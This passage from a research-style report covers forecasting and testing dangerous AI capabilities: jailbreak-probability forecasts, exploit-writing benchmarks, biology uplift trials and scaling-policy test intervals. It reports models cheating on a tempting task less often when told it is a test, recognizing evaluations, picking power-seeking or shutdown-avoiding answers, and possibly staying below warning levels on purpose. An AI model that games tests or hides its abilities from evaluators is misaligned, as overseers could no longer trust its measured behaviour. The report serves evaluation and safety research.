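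where A and γ are positive constants. They fit the line to the ten queries with the highest probabilities and extend it to larger values of n. The formula comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.034 percent and one in 1,000 has one above 0.25 percent. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 8 and 6, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.75.

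| Number of queries | −ln Q(n) | Estimated probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.034% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3.4% |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see nothing harmful. But the formula predicts that among 100,000 queries, one will produce a harmful response about once in 30 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They measured the probability that Claude models would give one particular harmful answer to each query. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 percent of the time. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell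 curve to all the results instead of focusing on the highest. The table gives each method's average error as a factor.

| What they forecast | Error with extreme-value theory | Error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 times | 320 times |

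The last two rows use tests of 1,000 queries. Most forecasts were within a factor of 10, so an average error of 50 times means that some were very far off. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and a 50-fold error in a one-in-a-billion probability has little practical effect. The method also underestimated the highest probability only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. This is reassuring because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model, while an overestimate might lead it to spend too much on precautions.

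The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test, in which they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether any query would have an elicitation probability above one half. In another experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different roles and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the more important cases, where the test had produced no probability above one half.

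Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as in the evaluation. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, but this is hard to check. They also assumed that later queries would resemble the ones in the test. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, so the worst query could be much more effective than predicted.

Unlike most capability tests, the chemistry experiments estimated how often a model's refusals would fail. They did not test whether the model's instructions would help anyone make a weapon. Evaluators could use the same method to look for rare successes at hacking exercises, but they would first have to measure a success probability for each exercise, which takes many runs.

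### Tests that are too easy or too familiar

A test stops being useful when models solve nearly everything in it. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks and reported that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

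New tasks can change the results for old models. When METR expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR could separate the effect of the new tasks from real progress because it had retested 14 older models. An evaluator who tests only the newest model on new tasks can't separate the two.

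Models can also do well on a test because they have seen its answers in training. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks it is more likely that the model was especially good at optimizing programs, which several of those tasks require.

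Keeping tasks private doesn't completely solve the problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public, and that few of the tasks fell into the range that mattered most for models in 2025. Many of those few were hacking contests, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training it on similar contests. The model would really get better at hacking, so the result would still be a valid warning about cyberattacks, but a misleading measure of how well the model can work alone on other things.

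### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses results from its pre-release tests. In 96 percent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The technical report accompanying AISI's publication, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

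The 96 percent figure may include runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test and then carried on as usual, so it doesn't measure how often the model changed its behavior. In its own behavioral tests, Anthropic tried to measure something closer to an effect by looking at the model's internal activity. A judge found evidence in 43 percent of the transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a specific choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic did not report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

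*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment by an outside researcher on how telling a model about a test changes its behavior. The researcher gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, it cheated in only 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task and calls it very tentative. The effect of telling a model about a test may also differ from the effect of the model working it out.

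This evidence concerns models' behavior rather than their capabilities, but a model that cheats less when it expects a test might also hold back on a hacking task, which would make its score too low. Evaluators can run the same task with and without signs of a test and compare the results. A large difference would show that they can't assume either score is accurate. A small difference would be less conclusive, because the model might have recognized the test both times.

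### From a test score to real harm

METR warns against reading its time horizons too literally. Its tasks are tidier than most real work, and agents do worse on messy ones. Agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks do. Task lengths are based on how long professionals new to each project take, so an experienced employee might finish a four-hour task much faster. Horizons also vary greatly between fields, so a long one in software doesn't imply that a model could plan laboratory work of the same length. METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it still needs to better understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities.

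Even an accurate success rate is only part of an estimate of harm. A simple version is

expected successful attacks = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate

If 1,000 people each make 10 attempts with a success rate of 0.1 percent, they should succeed about 10 times in total. A capability test helps estimate the success rate, but usually against a practice target. Real companies may notice an intruder and respond, possibly using the same models. Evaluators therefore have a reason to measure defensive skills too, as *SecRespond* does.

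A failure on an easy test can be more informative than a success. If a model with good tools and thousands of attempts can't break into an undefended practice network with known weaknesses, it is unlikely to manage the same attack on a well-defended company. If it does break in, the evaluators have learned only that they need a harder test. They could add defenders, remove the most obvious weaknesses, or have experienced attackers judge whether the model's method would work elsewhere.

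## Have dangerous capabilities arrived on trend?

Since 2023, evaluators have tested enough models to check whether dangerous capabilities arrived when forecasters expected. Forecasters can get the timing wrong, so that an ability arrives a year early, or underestimate how much a single new model will improve. It is worse for a developer if everyone misses a whole kind of ability because nobody was measuring it, since a developer whose forecast is off by a year at least has the right tests.

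### Hacking before April 2026

AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. It began with questions in a chat window, then used capture-the-flag challenges, and then built simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described fast but fairly regular progress. Models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from about 10 percent in early 2024, and the length of hacking task they could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months.

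Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best models would solve 55 percent of the Cybench hacking exercises by January 2026 with simple tools, or 66 percent with the best public setup. By April, one model was solving nearly all of them. The forecast was probably too low, as they had warned it might be.

### Claude Mythos Preview

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could repair important software before other models caught up. It was especially good at writing exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own program.

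*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared that model with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. In one test, the models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. In another, each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and the researchers graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a simple crash to complete control of the program.

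*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) added results from two new academic benchmarks. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. ExploitGym uses 898 repaired flaws in a wider range of software and gives the model two hours for each.

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs, crashes in the two lowest tiers | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
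| Open-source programs, complete control | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, working exploits for the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, flaws used to run the attacker's code | 0 | 21 |

Simple crashes only about doubled, while complete successes went from almost none to many. We would expect this pattern when an exploit takes several steps that must all work. ExploitBench scores the steps separately, and every model it tested could trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and later Claude models could also build the components of an exploit, and only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the protected memory area that contains such attacks. Cheng and colleagues call this barrier a "capability cliff".

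A tester with such a ladder in February could have seen that Opus 4.6 was partway up, but could not have told when the next model would reach the top. ExploitBench and ExploitGym did not exist yet, though, and when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it found no public exploit benchmark hard enough for the model.

A small test could also have easily missed the older model's ability in the Firefox results. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in "several hundred" attempts. If that means 300, a test of 100 attempts would have had about an even chance of finding no successes.

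Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. That makes it emergent in the weakest sense, but hardly mysterious, since writing an exploit is largely a matter of reading code, forming a guess about it and debugging. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That description was accurate, but it was a poor guide to what the next model could do.

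Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand that together cost nearly $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Nobody could have known in advance which run would find the flaw.

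### How far ahead of trend it was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index to judge the size of the jump. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of a straight line through the scores since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. It reached a level in April that the trend would have reached in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

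Seven months is a surprise, but a much smaller one than a rise from 0 to 21 exploits suggests. The index is smoother partly because it combines many tests, including some that earlier models already did well on. Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a capability has jumped. Every other model had failed all ten of its attempts at Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, and Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten. Ten failures can't rule out a success rate as high as 26 percent, so this result alone is weak evidence of a jump.

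The evidence is also weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. At 21 organizations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model for this work, and a search that large would have found many more flaws even with an older model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

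The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up at a time when hacking performance was already improving rapidly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, adds that Opus 4.6 had been a notable jump two months before. Evaluators had been watching for this kind of ability for years, so the main surprise was when it arrived and how large the improvement was.

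### Weaknesses in cryptography

The second major cyber result of 2026 is closer to a surprise in kind. On December 5, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company made its discovery separately. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

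Most of the hacking tests above measure whether a model can find or use mistakes in particular programs. A weakness in an encryption method can affect every program that uses it, even if the programmers made no mistakes. Progress on capture-the-flag challenges would have given little idea of when a model would find such a weakness. Progress in mathematics might have been a better guide, and OpenAI had already linked its models' falling training loss to results on open mathematical problems.

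Two separate discoveries make it less likely that the ability came from a lucky training run at one company. They don't show how large the advance was, because outsiders can't yet compare the attacks with the best human cryptographers had published.

### Time horizons and Cotra's forecast

The longest record for AI research comes from METR, which measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and may have grown faster in 2024.

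Some researchers expected progress to accelerate sharply that year. AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August, because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. GPT-5 arrived that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress was only somewhat faster than before.

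In January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Cotra forecast what the record would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20 and, after correcting an error in March, estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, so ten more months of progress seemed certain to take models well past 24 hours. Cotra guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

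In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That is close to Cotra's original median and far below the revised guess. The table shows the horizons predicted for that month by extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, using the doubling times that METR published in January.

| Doubling time | Years used to estimate it | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
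|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | 19 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 to 2025 | 36 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to 2025 | 90 hours |

The measured 27 hours falls between the two slower projections. A forecast based only on the most recent data would have been more than three times too high. However, the long-run trend was too slow in 2025. Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, a doubling every 196 days gives only about 8 hours by November 2026.

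These comparisons are rough because METR changed its tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would have grown from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to more than 50 hours. The new tasks probably explain why the level and the growth rate don't match. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed attempts when estimating human times raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Cotra's January forecast may therefore have been partly lucky, but the February result was a poor reason to abandon it.

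Equal percentage increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing the relationship between task length and difficulty to curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

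This could explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. Models crossed most of the easy stretch between those two releases, so their horizons could grow quickly without a matching gain in ability. Later doublings probably required more improvement than the earlier ones.

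### Whether AI research has sped up

A long time horizon would matter most if it let AI systems speed up the development of their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening at a leading company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's main estimate as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but lacked decisive evidence.

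This result surprised even forecasters known for expecting rapid progress, some of whom had written the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the speedup from AI "very unexpected" and five months ahead of that scenario. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the total acceleration is a factor of 2, AI's share is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given a 50 percent chance that AI systems would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. The group now expects this in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

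That is a large revision to base on a guess about causes. Anthropic's scores could also have risen faster because it scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, as nostalgebraist suggested.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, a small pilot with an encouraging method. People had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. This is a gain on one programming task, relative to an older AI model, so it doesn't show that research as a whole became 80 percent faster.

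Results from ordinary work suggest that some forecasts have been too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used index scores to estimate that the best models of September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. That is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's own estimate for its internal research work. Part of the gap may arise because Naam converted index scores into hours instead of using tests of those models on METR's tasks. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

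Epoch AI got a similar result on a smaller scale. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that led its capability index. Newsroom America reports that computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models still do worse on open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer, so forecasts based on checkable tasks are likely to overestimate progress on other tasks.

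### Biology

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that models might be able to fill in the missing steps of a large-scale biological attack within two or three years. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models acquired the relevant knowledge in about that time, but the evidence that they help novices in the laboratory is much weaker.

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access got 22 percent right on questions chosen to match their specialties, and OpenAI's o3 got 44 percent. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), most did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists on this test until after 2030. Further testing indicated that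 o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team, at least five years earlier than most of the experts expected.

A model that scores well on test questions may not be much help to a person, so two studies randomly gave novices either a model or only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave them eight sets of problems to solve at a computer, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had only the internet, and novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

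*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) ran the comparison in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic code. About four participants with access to models (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about five without access (6.6 percent).

| Laboratory result | With a model | Internet only |
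|---|---|---|
| Completed the main sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, but the differences could have been due to chance. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated improvement of 1.4 times, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a huge benefit from the models of mid-2025. It can't rule out that they doubled a novice's chances, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

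Written advice may not quickly teach novices to handle laboratory equipment or notice when something looks wrong. Trained biologists already have those skills and might gain more from a model that can solve unusual problems. The virology test shows that such help could be useful to them, but it doesn't measure how much faster or more successful they would be with it.

### ARC-AGI-3, a harmless comparison

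A score can rise sharply even on a benchmark that doesn't test anything dangerous. *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored below 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

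The scoring rule makes part of this rise look steeper. It rewards efficiency as well as success by squaring the ratio of human actions to the model's actions. If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and the model needs 100, the model gets only 1 percent of the credit. With 20 actions it gets 25 percent, and with 12 it gets 69 percent. A model with a very low score may therefore have completed some levels inefficiently.

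But scoring can't explain everything, because going from ten times as many actions as a person to nearly the same number would itself be a large improvement. The 30-point gap between the two setups has a separate cause, elicitation. An evaluator who used only the standard setup would have underestimated GPT-6.2 Astra, which got a perfect score with a different setup.

### Why a steady index can hide a jump

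General capability has risen more regularly than these individual results. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October. The index scores show how uneven this acceleration was:

| Period | Models compared | Index score | Average gain per month |
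|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 125.8 to 132.3 | 0.5 |
| May to December 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro to o1 | 132.3 to 142.3 | 1.5 |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | o1 to Gemini 3 Pro | 142.3 to 154.0 | 1.1 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the monthly rates are approximate. The rates fit Epoch AI's later analysis, which found a one-time jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a faster but steady trend. A forecaster in early 2024 would have missed that jump, but in 2025 the new trend would have been a reasonable guide to the following year.

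The steadiness comes partly from averaging. In a simple average of 15 benchmarks, a model whose score on one benchmark rose from zero to 50 percent while the others stayed the same would gain only 3.3 points. Epoch AI's formula is more complicated, but a leap in one narrow skill can still have little effect on the total. A steady index is therefore a good guide to when models will be stronger overall, but it does little to show that no particular skill has jumped.

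Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, and Anthropic attributes the model's hacking results to general improvement. If that is right, a forecaster might have anticipated some of the jump in hacking ability by measuring how exploit writing improved with general ability in earlier models. This would have required a test sensitive enough to detect those models' rare successes.

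### What the public knew and what developers knew

Some of the surprise in 2026 came from secrecy. Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview's hacking ability for about a month when it told the public. A month after that, METR published a time horizon for an early version of the model. METR cautions that its chart is an incomplete record of the strongest models, since it can't test every release and publishes estimates only for public models.

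The delay can be longer for evidence from inside a company. Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence about faster AI research that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers could not check how well the evidence supported them. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the US government about the weaknesses in cryptography before the public. A capability that a developer has watched grow for months can therefore look like a sudden jump to outsiders.

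What surprised the developers themselves is harder to establish, but Anthropic published one expectation that has so far turned out wrong. The company measures how much simulated money its models can steal by exploiting smart contracts, programs that control funds on a blockchain. For models before Opus 4.5, the total had doubled every 1.1 months, and Anthropic expected this growth to level off eventually. For later models, Cheng and colleagues found a doubling time of 0.7 months. This rate is imprecise because the updated test has only 12 contracts and a few valuable ones account for much of the money, but the growth had not slowed.

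Mythos Preview therefore fits only part of the argument for dangerous surprises. Outside forecasts were too low, and public benchmarks were too easy to measure the model. But Anthropic's staff looked for the ability in tests on real software and found it before a general release. Outsiders would need a forecast that Anthropic recorded before training, like the one OpenAI registered for GPT-4's programming scores, to know whether the staff had expected it.

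## Testing, thresholds and limits while models grow

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) promised to predict, before each training run, the model's capabilities and the chance that it would need stronger safeguards. These predictions were internal, for people such as executives and the board. The safety plan relied on testing a growing model often enough to notice a dangerous capability before it fully developed, rather than on the predictions. Other developers made similar plans, and parts of the approach have since entered European and Californian law.

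### Warning levels and test intervals

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Set a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards.
2. Set a lower warning level, using tests that a model should pass some time before it reaches the threshold.
3. Test so often that no model can get from below the warning level to above the threshold between two tests.
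4. When a model reaches the warning level, strengthen the safeguards or stop training before it crosses the threshold.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and put its own Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic counted anything a model could do after further training that cost less than 1 percent of the original training, since someone who stole the model might train it further too.

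The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the warning level so that a model at that level would need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. Suppose a model reaches the warning level at 100 units of effective compute and the threshold at 600. A model tested at 99 units would not set off the warning. By the next test, at 396 units, it would be past the warning level but still short of the threshold.

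If a model set off the warning and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If the measures weren't ready, it would pause training and find out whether the test had been too sensitive. If the model really was close to the threshold, Anthropic would not resume training until the measures were in place. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its parameters, and the company's leaders would decide whether to delete them.

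### How much time the margin gives

These intervals are multiples of effective compute, so the time they allow depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of G each year, a k-fold increase takes

months = 12 × log(k)/log(G)

With tenfold growth a year, a fourfold increase takes 12 × log₁₀(4), or 7.2 months. The last column of the table shows how long a developer has if one test result is just below the warning level and the next test comes after a fourfold increase.

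| Yearly growth in effective compute | Fourfold test interval | Sixfold margin | Time left after the latest possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 months | 15.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 10 times | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 4.7 months | 1.1 months |

If annual growth rises from tenfold to hundredfold, one year brings as much progress as two did before, so everything takes half as long. This concern is not just theoretical, since METR estimates that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026.

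Quarterly tests help a great deal. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises by a factor of only 1.8 in three months, so a developer whose model fell just short of the warning level would get the warning at the next quarterly test, with more than six months left. The fourfold rule matters mainly within one large training run. If a new model uses ten times as much computation as the last one and trains for 90 days at a constant rate, it will pass the fourfold mark on day 36 and the sixfold mark on day 54. If the last model was just below the warning level, the developer has those 18 days to test a partly trained model and decide whether to stop. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure a finished model.

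A margin in effective compute also doesn't correspond to a fixed margin in ability. In November 2026, METR found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double twice in a 7.2-month test interval, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours at one test could have a horizon of 108 hours at the next. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would double only about once in the same interval.

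Suppose a developer considers a 24-hour horizon dangerous and wants 9.3 months of warning. It could set the warning level at 9.5 hours if progress continued at the older rate. At the newer rate, that level would give less than five months of warning, so the developer would need to lower it to 4 hours. Developers therefore need to lower their warning levels when progress speeds up, even if the thresholds stay the same.

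We can also work out the margin a developer needs from the time it takes to react:

margin = G^((test interval + testing time + time to prepare safeguards)/12)

If a developer tests every three months, takes one month to run the tests and needs six months to prepare safeguards, its margin must cover ten months of growth. With tenfold yearly growth, the necessary margin is 10^(10/12), or 6.8, slightly more than Anthropic's. With hundredfold growth it is 46. If the developer stops training while it prepares the safeguards, the margin only has to cover four months of growth, which reduces it to 2.2 with tenfold growth and 4.6 with hundredfold.

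The margin must also cover errors in the tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that cheap fine-tuning can be worth far more than a sixfold increase in computation on some tasks, so if testers overlook it, their error could exceed the whole margin. Measuring effective compute can also introduce errors. Anthropic suggested tracking it through measures such as loss, which would have missed the gains from GPT-4o to o3, although Anthropic's three-month rule would have called for a new test anyway.

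Models may also recognize which tests matter. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents investigate 19 tests of models' behavior and 36 tests of their capabilities. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two groups apart, often because an environment looked fake. A warning level doesn't work if a model can choose to stay below it, though this finding doesn't show that any model did worse on purpose.

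### When tests could not rule out danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. It had decided that it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

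In one test, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The result made it hard to argue that the model was safely below the threshold. It didn't prove that the model was dangerous, because someone who can write a plan may still be unable to carry it out.

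The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force let the company use its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore needed evidence of safety, and uncertain results counted in favor of stronger safeguards. If the policy had required proof of danger before stronger safeguards applied, the same results would have let Anthropic release the model with its ordinary ones.

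That is sensible when tests can easily miss an ability. The level 3 safeguards included programs that block dangerous answers about chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Using them unnecessarily would cost some money and inconvenience some biologists, while leaving them out could contribute to a catastrophe. The later laboratory trial of mid-2025 models was inconclusive about whether they helped novices, so it doesn't settle whether Opus 4 needed the precaution.

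The decision was also relatively easy because the safeguards were ready. If they hadn't been, the policy would have required Anthropic to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. The company would have had to judge what was acceptable while it had a finished product ready to release.

### What replaced the fixed intervals

OpenAI planned in December 2023 to test after every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind planned in May 2024 to test after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, those intervals last 3.6 and 9.3 months. Both companies left the fixed multiples out of the versions of their plans published in 2025. In October 2024, Anthropic kept its rule of testing after every fourfold increase but lengthened its time interval for testing from three months to six.

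The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, no longer tie testing to effective compute. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, its safeguards and its reasons for continuing. Between these reports, it publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model used only internally, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

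The current policy has four thresholds:

- Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons.
- Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones.
- Enough access and independence that AI systems could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe.
- Automation of research in areas such as AI itself.

There is no separate threshold for hacking, the ability that jumped most visibly in 2026. Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so the company can act without a threshold. But outsiders have no stated level to check such a decision against.

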